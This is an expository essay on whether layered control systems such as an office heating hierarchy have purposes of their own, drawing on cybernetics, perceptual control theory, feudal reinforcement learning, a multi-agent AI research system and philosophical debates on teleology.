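# Whether a layered machine has purposes, and which level defines them

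## What do "purpose" and "level" mean when said of a machine?

Engineers often build machines in layers, so that one layer sets the goal for the layer beneath it. People describe such machines in terms of purpose, saying that a valve is for keeping the pressure steady or that an autopilot is trying to hold a course. Whether these descriptions are literally true, and of which layer, is an old question in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which took shape in the 1940s) and in the philosophy of mind and biology. Both "purpose" and "level" have several meanings, and some of the disagreement comes from writers using the same word for different things.

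The heating system of an office building has enough layers to show most of these meanings. A thermostat on the wall of a room holds the air at a set temperature. A supervisor, a second and slightly more sophisticated controller, adjusts that setting to keep the people in the room comfortable. A building manager, a person with a budget, sets the supervisor by deciding how warm counts as comfortable and how much fuel is too much. The two lower layers follow an example from Heylighen and Joslyn's *Control hierarchy*, an entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopaedia of cybernetics. In their version, an infrared sensor detects whether anybody is in the room. The thermostat gets a higher setting when the room is occupied and a lower one when it is empty, which keeps the room pleasant for those present without wasting fuel.

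Each layer gets its purpose from a different kind of source, and the thermostat gets its purpose from two. The thermostat is for keeping the air at, say, 21 degrees. Its manufacturer decided before it was installed that it would regulate temperature, and the supervisor sets the target. The supervisor is for comfort at a reasonable cost in the manager's view, though the occupants may see it differently on a cold morning. The manager, as a person, does not have a purpose in the way a thermostat does, but the manager's job does, because the building's owner pays someone to keep tenants content so that they renew their leases.

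### The loop inside the thermostat

A thermostat works by a feedback loop. A sensor measures the air temperature, called the sensed value, and the thermostat compares it with the temperature set on the dial, called the reference value. The difference between them is the error. If the air is at 19 degrees and the dial is set to 21, the error is two degrees and the thermostat switches the boiler on. As the air warms, the error shrinks, and when it reaches zero the thermostat switches the boiler off. If an open window cools the room again, the cycle repeats. Engineers call this feedback negative because it acts to reduce the error.

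The reference value is a physical fact about the device's present state, such as the position of a dial or a number in memory. This removes an old objection to teleology, the explanation of things by their ends or purposes. Scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Ernst von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who called that belief "a species of superstition". A room at 21 degrees is in the future, and will never exist if the boiler breaks, but the setting of 21 already exists and causes the device to act. In von Glasersfeld's account, the goal of a feedback device is inside the mechanism and exists in the present.

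Unlike a thermostat, a magnetic compass holds no target value to compare anything with. It looks as if it has a goal because its needle swings back to north whenever someone pushes it aside. But as von Glasersfeld points out, the magnetic field outside the needle wholly determines where it comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane. A thermostat's behaviour depends on how the temperature it senses compares with its setting, so the same air can produce different behaviour. At 20 degrees, the boiler runs if the dial is set to 21 and stays off if it is set to 18.

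### Purpose for and purpose in

In 1969, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask proposed distinguishing purposes *for* a system from purposes *in* it. A purpose for a system is what someone outside it wants it to do. Strictly, a purpose in a system is a goal that the system's own mechanism represents and pursues.

The purpose for an old mechanical adding machine is obviously to give correct sums, since that is what the shopkeeper who bought it wants. But it is hard to find a purpose in the machine, in the strict sense. When someone enters 7 and 5, the wheels turn until they show 12, and they stop there because of the way the teeth mesh. No part of the machine holds the right answer in advance or checks the result against it. If a tooth breaks and the wheels show 11, nothing in the machine corrects the error, so the shopkeeper has to notice it.

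The thermostat has both a purpose in it, which is to keep the air at its sensor at 21 degrees, and a purpose for it, which is to keep the manager's tenants comfortable. On a day when a cold draught runs along the floor, the air at the sensor may be exactly 21 degrees while people shiver at their desks. The thermostat is then achieving the first purpose perfectly but failing at the second, and inspecting the loop alone would not reveal the failure.

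A purpose for a thing can exist before the thing does. In von Glasersfeld's example, a person tired of buying matches decides to design a cigarette lighter. Lighting cigarettes is the purpose for the lighter while the lighter is still an idea. In his contrasting example, archaeologists dig up an unknown object, discover that it produces a flame when handled in a certain way, and conclude that producing a flame was its purpose. Pask called this the purpose of a thing, a purpose in an observer's description. The archaeologists infer the purpose from what the object does, so they could be wrong in a way that the designer, who knows what she wanted, could not easily be. Von Glasersfeld sees no harm in biologists speaking of the purpose of an organ in this descriptive sense, as long as they do not go on to infer a purpose for the organ, which would imply an outside designer.

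Pask also put forward a stronger hypothesis, that whatever has a purpose for it has a purpose in it as well. "People do not build purposeless machines", he wrote. Whether the hypothesis is true depends heavily on what "in" means. Von Glasersfeld reads it generously. Someone designed the compass to show where north is, so he counts that purpose as in the compass, however the compass serves it. On this reading the hypothesis can hardly be false, but it tells us nothing about the compass that we did not already know from its maker. On the strict reading, the adding machine and the lighter are both counterexamples. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had in effect already contested the hypothesis in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called the view that all machines are purposeful "untenable" and cited the clock, whose designer has a purpose but whose movement is not directed towards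 any final condition. Von Glasersfeld answers another of their examples, the roulette wheel, by remarking that its makers design it to produce random numbers and would count it a costly failure if it did not. He is correct, but this establishes only a purpose for the wheel, not a purpose in it.

Other cyberneticians have disagreed about where purpose belongs. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Purpose* gives two definitions. For the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, purpose is an internal project or program that a thing's components represent and carry out. For Klaus Krippendorff, purpose belongs to the larger system that a thing forms with its user, and is not inherent in the thing itself. The purpose of a hammer, for example, is for a craftsman to drive nails. By Krippendorff's definition, even a well-wired thermostat has no purpose in it while it sits on a warehouse shelf. The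 two definitions resemble Pask's "in" and "for", except that each is presented as the full meaning of "purpose".

Gertrudis van de Vijver, whom von Glasersfeld quotes, sets the stricter condition that a genuinely purposive system must construct the representation of its goal as well as possess it. The thermostat fails this test because its setting comes from elsewhere. If an engineer puts the thermostat and the supervisor into one box, the box constructs the figure of 21 from its sensor's readings of the room and a rule about comfort, but the rule still comes from the manager. Whether the machine passes therefore depends partly on where one draws its boundary and partly on which of its goals one asks about, and a machine could pass at one layer and fail at the next. Von Glasersfeld himself accepts that a device whose user sets the reference value has a purpose in it, which seems right for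 the plain sense of "represents and pursues".

### Three orderings under one word

"Hierarchy" first meant an arrangement of angels. Evolving Thoughts' *On hierarchies* attributes this use to the early Christian writer known as Pseudo-Dionysius, and says later writers applied the word to the Church, where priests report to bishops and bishops to archbishops. Armies are organized similarly. The word is now also used for arrangements in which nobody reports to anybody, and when applied to a machine it can mean at least three different orderings.

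In a control hierarchy, the output of one layer is the goal of the layer below, as when the supervisor sets the temperature that the thermostat maintains. In a part-whole hierarchy, the things at one level are made of the things at the level below, as a thermostat is made of a sensor, a switch and a case. People and devices also form a chain in which each designs or instructs the next. For example, an engineer designs the thermostat, a programmer writes the supervisor's rules, and an owner tells the manager what to spend.

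The botanist Timothy Allen, whose summary of the field appears in P2P Foundation's *Hierarchy Theory*, distinguishes control from containment. An army consists of its soldiers, but the general who commands them does not. Psych Web, an online psychology text, likewise notes that employers are not physically made up of their employees. Allen lists five ways one level may be above another: it may be the context of the lower level, constrain it, behave more slowly, hold together more tightly, or contain it. He adds that these often occur together, which probably explains why people treat "above" as a single relation.

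In the heating system, these senses of "level" do not all give the same ordering. The supervisor constrains the thermostat and is slower, since it may change the setting a few times a day while the thermostat switches the boiler several times an hour. But the supervisor does not contain the thermostat, and could run on a computer in another city. One thing can also contain another without controlling it. The heating system as a whole contains the thermostat, but the setting comes from another part of the system, not from the whole. Similarly, an older kind of thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms, but nothing gives the strip a temperature to aim at.

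Designing a machine is different from controlling it or having it as a part. The engineer who designed the thermostat may have retired years ago. She sends no signal to the dial, and the thermostat is not a part of her. But she gave the dial a range of 5 to 30 degrees, so the supervisor cannot set it to 35. Suppose she designed it for greenhouses. She meant it to keep seedlings alive, while the layer that now sets it exists to serve office workers. These two "higher" sources then give the thermostat different purposes, even though the machine has no fault.

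The claim that a layer gets its purpose "from above" could therefore mean that the supervisor supplies the setpoint of 21, that the thermostat's place in the whole heating system makes it a device for warming rooms, or that the engineer's plans made it one before the system existed. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a technician can establish the supervisor's part by tracing a wire, but can't establish the engineer's intentions that way.

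### Being about something

Philosophers of mind also use the term intentionality, which is the property of being about something or directed at it. The belief that the room is cold is about the room, and the fear of the fuel bill is about the bill. Intentionality is different from doing things on purpose, despite the similar wording. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Intending is only one way for the mind to be directed at something. An occupant who intends to shut the window is in a state directed at the window, but so is a colleague who believes it is open and doesn't intend to do anything about it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) calls the connection between intentionality and the ordinary idea of intention "only a peripheral"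 one.

Franz Brentano, who revived the term in 1874, stressed that the object of a directed state need not exist. Goals have this feature. A thermostat set to 21 in a room at 19 is directed, if at anything, at a temperature the room does not have. Brentano also claimed that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that no physical phenomenon does. Someone who accepts this but still wants to find a purpose in a thermostat could say that a machine's purpose requires no intentionality, only the right kind of loop, or that the dial is about temperature only because people treat it that way, just as a written word gets its meaning from the people who use it. Philosophers call the latter derived intentionality, in contrast to original intentionality, which does not depend on anything else's. Someone who likes neither option can reject Brentano's claim, but must then explain how a physical device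 comes to be about anything.

### Two questions and a missing top

The first question is whether a layered machine, or any of its layers, has a purpose of its own, or whether only people have purposes for it. The second is whether the layers above, the mechanism below, or some combination of the two determines a layer's purpose.

In the heating system, we can explain each layer's goal by the layer above it, but this doesn't settle which level defines the machine's purposes, because there is no obvious place to stop. The thermostat aims at 21 because of the supervisor, and the supervisor aims at comfort because of the manager. The manager aims at comfort because the owner wants a full building, and the owner wants a full building in order to repay a loan. The engineering doesn't provide a stopping place either. In the scheme Heylighen and Joslyn describe in Principia Cybernetica Web, designers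 can add control layers arbitrarily by making the goal at each level depend on the action of the level above it.

Suppose a layer has a purpose only if a higher layer gave it one. A highest layer, if there is one, would have no purpose to pass down, because nothing is above it. If there is no highest layer, every purpose comes from further up, and it is unclear how any layer got one. So either the rule is wrong for at least one layer, or the thermostat's purpose must come from some other source.

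## How does one level set the goal of the next?

The supervisor in the office heating system sets the thermostat's goal by sending it a number. Engineers and psychologists have also described layers that pass goals down as steps in a plan, as rewards for obedience, or as instructions in ordinary language. These methods differ in how much of the higher layer's purpose they convey to the layer below. Usually they convey very little, and in at least one case the designers intended this.

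### Reference values

The American engineer William Powers worked out in detail how one level could pass goals down to the next as numbers. His *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) treats living things as stacks of feedback loops. In his theory, a loop controls what it senses, not what it does. A driver on a windy road, for example, keeps turning the wheel to hold the car's position steady, because the wind would push the car off the road if the wheel stayed still.

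A good feedback loop resists anyone who pushes on it but is easy to steer by changing its reference value. In *Texts in Cybernetic Theory* (1988), a conference workbook of the American Society for Cybernetics, Powers gives the example of a ship's gun with a motor that holds the barrel in position. Someone who leans on the barrel can't move it, because the motor pushes back at the slightest deviation in the sensed position. But the gun's operator can swing it around by turning a knob between two fingers. The knob changes the reference value, and the motor then works to reduce the new error. Each level in Powers's hierarchy steers the level below in the same way, by changing its reference value.

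By Powers's count, the human body has 600 to 800 loops at its lowest level of behaviour, each of which controls the strain that sensors register in one tendon. A reference signal comes down to the spinal cord, where nerve cells subtract the sensed strain from it, and the difference drives the muscle. The reference signal specifies how much strain the sensors should register, and the muscle contracts by however much that takes. Powers thought earlier writers were mistaken to describe the signal as a command to contract the muscle by a certain amount.

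A copy of each strain signal also travels upward. A second-level system combines several of these copies into a new quantity, compares that quantity with its own reference value, and amplifies the error. It sends the result down to the tendon loops as their reference values. Each higher level works the same way. It perceives something built from the perceptions below it, and its output specifies what the level below should perceive. Only the lowest level exerts force on the world.

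In the main example of the 1973 book, a person moves a stick to keep a spot of light on a target. The top level perceives where the spot is relative to the target, and its error sets the goal for the stick's felt position. The error in that felt position then sets the muscle tension.

A loop often takes its reference value from several higher systems at once. Powers treats the net value as a weighted sum of their outputs, so it may be one that none of them would have produced alone. If a comfort controller's output is 22 degrees and a fuel-saving controller subtracts 1.5, the thermostat will hold the room at 20.5. Powers argues that higher systems can share lower ones and still each control their own quantity, much as several simultaneous equations can be solved for a shared set of unknowns. But this requires that the quantities can vary independently and that there are enough lower loops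 for the higher systems to use. With only one thermostat, the comfort controller and the fuel-saving controller can't both reach their targets.

Some of the body's reference values visibly change. Cziko (2000) gives the example of fever in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*. At the start of a fever, a person whose temperature is already above normal feels cold and shivers, because the body's reference value has risen above its actual temperature. When the fever breaks, the reference value drops back and the person sweats. An infected desert iguana, which can't warm itself from within, reaches the raised value by moving closer to a heat lamp. Cziko attributes the change in reference value to a higher-level control system, but concedes that nobody fully understands how the body makes it. Fever is therefore good evidence that reference values change, but weaker evidence that a hierarchy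 of loops changes them.

The case for Powers's upper levels is weaker. He proposed nine levels in 1973 and eleven by 1988, running from the intensity of a sensation to principles and to whole "systems" such as a self or a society. Anatomy gives some support to the lowest levels. He acknowledged that from the fourth level upward, brain experiments gave less help and he relied more on finding plausible definitions. Even if his list of human levels is wrong, engineers can still build a machine in which one level sets the goal of the next.

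Cziko uses the hierarchy to interpret questions about why and how people do things. If we ask why Mr Smith is buying a newspaper, the answer lies in his goal one level up, to check share prices. If we ask how he is buying it, the answer lies in his goals one level down, to reach the shop and put money on the counter.

### The heating system in numbers

A short calculation shows how a lower goal can move while a higher one stays still. Suppose that the heater's output rises in proportion to the thermostat's error, instead of simply switching on and off. Call the thermostat's reference value r1 and the air temperature at its sensor p1. Without any heating, the room would settle at d = 5 degrees. For each degree of error, the heater warms the room by k1 = 100 degrees, which sounds absurd, but the error never gets near a whole degree. The air temperature is then

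p1 = k1(r1 − p1) + d, which rearranges to p1 = (k1·r1 + d)/(1 + k1).

The supervisor perceives how warm the room feels to the people in it, p2. This depends on the air and also on h, the effect of things like sunshine or a cold wall, so that p2 = p1 + h. The manager has given the supervisor a reference value of r2 = 21. The supervisor multiplies its own error by k2 = 50, and the result becomes the thermostat's reference value:

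r1 = k2(r2 − p2).

Solving these equations gives p1 = (k1·k2·(r2 − h) + d)/(1 + k1 + k1·k2), and the other values follow from it. The table shows what happens when a wall turns cold and makes the room feel two degrees cooler than its air temperature.

| Situation | Supervisor's goal (r2) | Thermostat's goal (r1) | Air temperature (p1) | Felt temperature (p2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm wall (h = 0) | 21 | 20.74 | 20.59 | 20.59 |
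| Cold wall (h = −2) | 21 | 22.72 | 22.55 | 20.55 |
| Cold wall, no supervisor | none | 20.74 | 20.59 | 18.59 |
| Warm wall, manager chooses 23 | 23 | 22.72 | 22.55 | 22.55 |

When the wall turns cold, the supervisor raises the thermostat's goal from about 20.7 to 22.7 degrees, while its own goal stays at 21. The occupants feel a change of only 0.04 degrees. Without the supervisor, the thermostat would have held the air at the same temperature, and the occupants would have felt the full two-degree change.

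The thermostat's goal is also 22.72 in the last row, where the wall is warm and the manager has asked for a hotter room. The thermostat cannot distinguish the two cases, because it receives a target temperature but not the manager's figure or any information about the wall or how the room feels. The supervisor does receive the air temperature from below, which it needs to calculate the felt temperature.

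The figures also illustrate why Powers thought that reference signals do not skip levels on their way down. Suppose the manager adds two degrees at the thermostat directly, without changing the supervisor's goal. The room then feels too warm by the supervisor's standard, so the supervisor lowers its own contribution, and the air ends up only 0.04 degrees warmer. The supervisor treats the manager's adjustment as a disturbance like any other, so anyone who wants a warmer room has to change r2.

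In every row that has a supervisor, the room feels between 0.4 and 0.5 degrees colder than the supervisor's goal, because the supervisor's output is proportional to its error. With no error, it would set the thermostat to zero. Engineers usually correct this by letting the output build up over time until the error disappears.

The calculation ignores delay and stability, since it assumes both loops have already settled. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, calls this a quasi-static analysis. He says it can't predict behaviour near the limits of a system's speed and would be no use to someone designing a control system.

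The omission matters a great deal here. If the supervisor recalculates at intervals and the thermostat settles in between, the system never reaches the equilibrium in the table, even though that equilibrium exists. When the wall turns cold, the felt temperature drops to 18.59, the error is 2.41, and the supervisor sets the thermostat to 121 degrees. At the next step, the supervisor sets it to nearly 5,000 degrees below zero.

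Powers describes a remedy in which the output moves only part of the way towards its newly calculated value at each step. With these numbers, moving about 2 per cent of the way works best, and the swings grow if it moves more than about 4 per cent. A higher layer that makes strong corrections to the layer below must therefore make them gradually.

### Plans

In 1960, the year Powers and two colleagues published their first paper on control systems, the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed another way for one goal to govern others. Their book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* breaks behaviour into TOTE units, which test, operate, test again and exit. A unit's operate step can contain other TOTE units, and the plan fixes the order in which they run.

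Hammering a nail is the best-known example. The top unit tests whether the nail is flush with the wood. If the nail sticks up, the unit runs its operation, hammering, and tests again. It exits when the nail is flush. Hammering consists of two smaller units. One tests whether the hammer is up and lifts it if it isn't, and the other tests whether the hammer is down and strikes if it isn't.

The unit that lifts the hammer already contains its own test, and the top unit determines only when it runs. The top unit sends it no number, only a signal to start, so the lifting unit receives even less than the thermostat does. Nothing in the lifting unit refers to the nail or to the unit that runs next, and it would lift the hammer in the same way if the plan were for cracking nuts. In this mechanism, the higher level sets a goal by selecting one of those the lower level already has.

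In the American Society for Cybernetics workbook, Powers complained of the TOTE unit's "unfortunate lease on life". He also listed the idea that control alternates between an error and a correction as one of the early cyberneticians' mistakes. In his own model, all levels work continuously and at the same time. In the hammering plan, by contrast, nothing tests the nail while the hammer is rising.

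Powers seems to be right about a gun barrel or a room temperature, which something might disturb at any moment. But some goals have to be met in order. On a Monday morning, the supervisor has to get water moving through the pipes before it lights the burner, because continuously adjusting the burner can't make up for a pump that isn't running.

The two mechanisms can work together. An example in Principia Cybernetica Web breaks the goal of staying hydrated into drinking a glass of water, bringing the glass to the lips, and keeping the hand steady. The drinker brings the glass to the lips at one point in the sequence, but has to keep the hand steady throughout.

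Powers's own theory allows for plans. His 1973 book describes a program in human beings as a fixed list of reference values for lower systems, with points where the next item depends on circumstances. His later list of levels includes both sequences and programs. A plan can therefore be one layer of a control hierarchy, sending down one reference value after another while the loops below follow each in turn.

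### Reward

A thermostat can use its reference value as soon as it arrives, but the lower levels of the hierarchy in Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992) have to learn what their orders mean. The hierarchy uses reinforcement learning, in which a program discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) credits Dayan and Hinton with the first idea for a hierarchical version of the method, although their paper cites earlier work on similar systems.

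In one design, a manager sets a task for the sub-manager below it and rewards or punishes the sub-manager for the result. A super-manager does the same to the manager. These names are metaphors, since each manager is a table of numbers estimating how good each available order is in each situation.

At first, an order is a label with no particular effect on what the sub-manager does. But the reward depends on which order is in force, so the sub-manager gradually learns to choose different actions under different orders. For Dayan and Hinton, an order's meaning to a trained sub-manager is how it influences those choices.

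Under a principle called reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager only for obedience. Suppose a program is searching a maze for a hidden goal, and a manager orders its sub-manager to go south. If the program goes east instead and lands on the goal, the sub-manager gets no reward, even though the manager's own task is complete. If the program goes south and the goal isn't there, the sub-manager still gets its reward. This lets the lower levels learn to move around the maze well before the program has found the goal, and to keep learning even while their managers are giving them bad orders.

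They also hid information in both directions. A sub-manager does not know what task the super-manager has set the manager, and the super-manager does not know how the manager gets its task done. The sub-manager receives an order and, afterwards, a reward or punishment, but not the purpose behind the order.

Dayan and Hinton tested the design in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a barrier and a goal in an unknown place. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, and assigned a manager to each area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search within the current area. The top level could order only a search, and the lowest level could only move. A manager updated its estimates only when all the levels below had carried out their orders, so that the estimates weren't based on moves that hadn't been ordered.

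They compared the system with a standard, single-level learner on the average number of steps each needed to reach the goal. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible or pointless orders. After that it learned much faster, since a high-level manager could send the program straight to a distant part of the maze. When they moved the goal, the system was again slow at first, because it kept searching the old place, but then it explored efficiently. Tests on mazes of other sizes suggested that the advantage appears sooner when the task is more complex.

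Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the settings, so the experiment shows that such a hierarchy can win, but not how large its advantage would generally be. The trained system also made some poor moves, such as going north from a square where south was better, because of where the boundaries between areas happened to fall.

Withholding the higher purpose can waste time, as they acknowledge, because a sub-manager that knew the super-manager's task could sometimes bypass its own manager. But if every sub-manager had all the relevant information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze, and dividing the work would gain nothing.

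A thermostat stores its reference value and computes its own error. In the feudal system, the manager needs a criterion for success, and the sub-manager receives only a signal of whether it succeeded. A trained sub-manager does have estimates of its distance to the area it was ordered to reach, which arguably counts as representing a goal. If so, it acquired that goal through many rounds of reward and not from the order alone, since the same order would not direct an untrained sub-manager to that area.

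Reference values and rewards can also work together. Dayan and Hinton describe a system by J. W. Jameson, also from 1992, in which a high-level learner sent a low-level one something like a path to follow. The low-level learner's reinforcement depended on the square of its deviation from that path. The system learned to balance an upended pole for long periods.

### Written instructions

Some recent AI systems pass goals down in writing. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a research system made up of several agents, meaning language models that repeatedly use tools such as web search. A lead agent plans how to research a user's question, creates subagents to look into different parts of it, and writes each one a description of its task. The subagents search at the same time and return their findings to the lead agent, which then creates more subagents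 or compiles an answer.

In early versions, the lead agent could write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". These were too vague. One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries.

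The lead agent also misjudged how much effort to ask for, at one point creating 50 subagents for simple queries. The developers therefore added rules about effort to its instructions, such as using one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research.

Dayan and Hinton withheld the higher purpose by design, but here the subagents can miss it simply because the lead agent failed to write it down. Each subagent has its own instructions and its own context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. In the 2025 version, the subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them once they had started. A supervisor can correct a bad reference value minutes after sending it to the thermostat, but this lead agent had to wait until the whole batch of subagents had finished. Anthropic also found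 that small changes to the lead agent could change the subagents' behaviour unpredictably.

The more basic difference is that the subagent has to interpret its goal. A thermostat setting of 22.7 has only one meaning, while "research the semiconductor shortage" could describe at least two quite different projects. Cziko compares a car's cruise control with a human driver. The cruise control has a button that sets its reference value, but a passenger who wants the driver to slow down can only ask, and the driver perceives the request and may or may not act on it. Although a subagent is a machine, it is like the driver in this respect. Its instructions reach it as text, by the same route as the web pages it goes on to read, and its goal depends partly on how it interprets those instructions.

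This kind of delegation can work well. On the company's own research test, a system with the model Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The system found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent failed after a series of slow searches.

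However, these are a developer's figures for its own product, and they don't isolate the effect of delegating. Systems with several agents used about 15 times as many tokens (the small units of text a model processes) as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. In a separate test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using more tokens, and Anthropic itself says such systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens to solve the problem. It also says they suit tasks that split into independent parts, and that most coding tasks are a poor fit.

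### When is another level needed?

The Finnish social philosopher Arvid Aulin proposed a general answer, the law of requisite hierarchy. *Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Joslyn, 1993) states that the weaker the available regulators are on average, and the greater their uncertainty, the more hierarchy an organization needs to get the same result. Aulin had human societies in mind. *The Law of Requisite Hierarchy* (Aulin-Ahmavaara, 1979) uses the law to examine the conditions under which social classes exist. According to the abstract of *Self-Steering and Social Hierarchy; The Sociocybernetics of Arvid Aulin*, Aulin inferred that a society needs less hierarchy as its production per person rises.

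The law is easier to check on a heating system. Principia Cybernetica Web explains that one control loop reduces the effect of disturbances but generally lets some of it through, and that a second loop on top may remove the rest. Suppose a cold front lowers the unheated temperature of the room from 5 degrees to −5. With the strong thermostat of the earlier calculation (k1 = 100), the air cools by only 0.1 degrees without a supervisor. Adding one reduces this to 0.002 degrees, an improvement too small to be worth buying. With a weak thermostat (k1 = 4), the air cools by 2 degrees, and the same supervisor cuts this to 0.05. A second level therefore has more to correct when the lower loop is weaker.

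Besides making up for weakness, a new level can perceive a quantity that the level below does not. The thermostat senses the air, but the cold wall affects the people, so the room needs a supervisor that senses this effect. The thermostat's inability to sense it could be counted as a kind of uncertainty, which would bring it under Aulin's law, but more heating power would not remove it.

Extra levels also do harm, because the more levels a signal passes through, the more noise, corruption and delay it is likely to suffer. Principia Cybernetica Web therefore recommends using few levels and making each as capable as possible. Anthropic similarly suggests that the subagents in its research system save some of their work to files and pass up only a reference to it, so that results don't lose information on their way through the lead agent.

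## Can observation show that a level has a purpose?

An engineer can read the goals of the office heating system off its wiring diagram. A visitor without the diagram sees only the boiler starting and stopping, and must infer whether anything in the building is aiming at a temperature. Biologists and psychologists are always in the visitor's position, since animals and people don't come with diagrams. Some writers have held that having a goal is just behaving in the right way, and others that behaviour alone can never establish one. Experimenters have interfered with systems to see how they respond, and computer scientists have tried to turn the question into a calculation.

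### Torpedoes, clocks and guns

In a 1943 paper, Rosenblueth and colleagues tried to define purpose by behaviour, by which they meant any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Their method considers what the object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, and deliberately leaves out how the object is built.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides behaviour in a series of two-way splits. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. Purposeful behaviour may or may not use feedback, and feedback behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to, while a cat predicts, running towards where the mouse is about to be. A person throwing a stone at a moving target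 has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, which the paper calls second-order prediction.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism qualifies because its movements lead towards contact with a ship. A clock doesn't qualify because its movement has no final condition. A gun doesn't qualify either. People can use it for a definite purpose or fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to what it does.

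"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet it also describes a class of purposeful behaviour without it. The explanation seems to be that signals from the goal must arrive at some time, though not necessarily during the action. A snake sees the frog before it strikes, but strikes too fast to correct its movement. The class also includes a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object, although the machine can't detect light. The only signals from the goal went to the person who aimed it, so it is hard to see why the purpose should be in the machine.

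A single shot may not reveal the difference between a torpedo and a shell, since both can travel straight to a stationary ship. If the ship moves after the launch, only the torpedo turns. The two differ in what they would do in other circumstances, so an observer has to see or create some of those circumstances.

Success isn't a reliable sign of purpose either. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that overcorrects, swinging more and more widely until it misses its target. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water but spills it because the hand swings in the same way. The patient's purpose is obviously to drink, even though the attempt fails.

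"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that its definition of purposeful behavior is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful. The paper bases the concept on voluntary action. A person who picks up a glass selects a purpose, not a set of muscle contractions, and the paper calls this a physiological fact rather than a matter of interpretation. That may well be true, but it is a fact about what happens inside the person, which the paper's method leaves out.

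### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that these definitions admitted almost anything. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that even a perfectly still object "behaves" under them if other things are moving around it. The definitions left "correlation" undefined, so he took it in its ordinary sense of standing in some mutual relation. On that reading, even the clock could have a goal. When its spring runs down, the hands stop at a particular angle at a particular moment, and this final condition is correlated in time with whatever else happens then.

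Taylor also raised the example of a compass needle returning to north. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in the 1943 paper. But according to von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, they came to think it desirable to regard the needle's return as purposeful, with the resting position as its goal, though they still classed its behaviour as passive.

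This was a large concession, because in 1943 they had classified purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour. If the needle has a goal, it is hard to deny that a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl has one too.

Their reply also contained a better argument, which Cziko quotes at the start of *The Engineering of Purpose*. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanism were steering instead of a person. It makes very little difference to the man, who should expect the car to turn when he turns either way.

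In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted the complaint that he had not explained his own conception of purpose, and he then explained it in terms of beliefs and desires, both in a broad sense. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also said that it is hard to identify an inanimate object's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Hans Jonas later made a related objection, that the torpedo serves a purpose but does not have one of its own.

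Taylor was right about the wording of the definition, but his objection is weaker against the mechanism it was meant to describe. He described a feedback device as one in which the effects of its behaviour act back on it as causes. Von Glasersfeld replies that this overlooks the reference value. Someone who finds that value can identify the thermostat's goal without asking what its owner wants. But the visitor has seen only the boiler, and so has not observed the reference value, which is inside the thermostat.

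### Black boxes and the intentional stance

Engineers call a system a black box when they can observe its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between. Pask argued in 1969 that watching a black box can show only that it behaves as though it had a goal. An observer needs a model of the box's inner organization to say that it has one.

For any finite record of behaviour, an engineer could in principle build a device that produces the same record without comparing anything with a reference value. In a week of steady weather, for example, a timer that runs the boiler for twenty minutes in every hour could hold a room at 21 degrees. A visitor's record of temperatures would look much like the record for a thermostat, although the timer has no sensor and no target. On a cold night the room would fall below 21 degrees, which would reveal the difference. But an engineer could add an outdoor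 thermometer and a table of running times for different kinds of weather. The improved timer would also cope with the cold night, and would fail only when somebody opened a window.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett took a very different view, set out most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to want and believe in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever is sensible. Dennett held that if this last method predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and that there is no further fact for an observer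 to discover.

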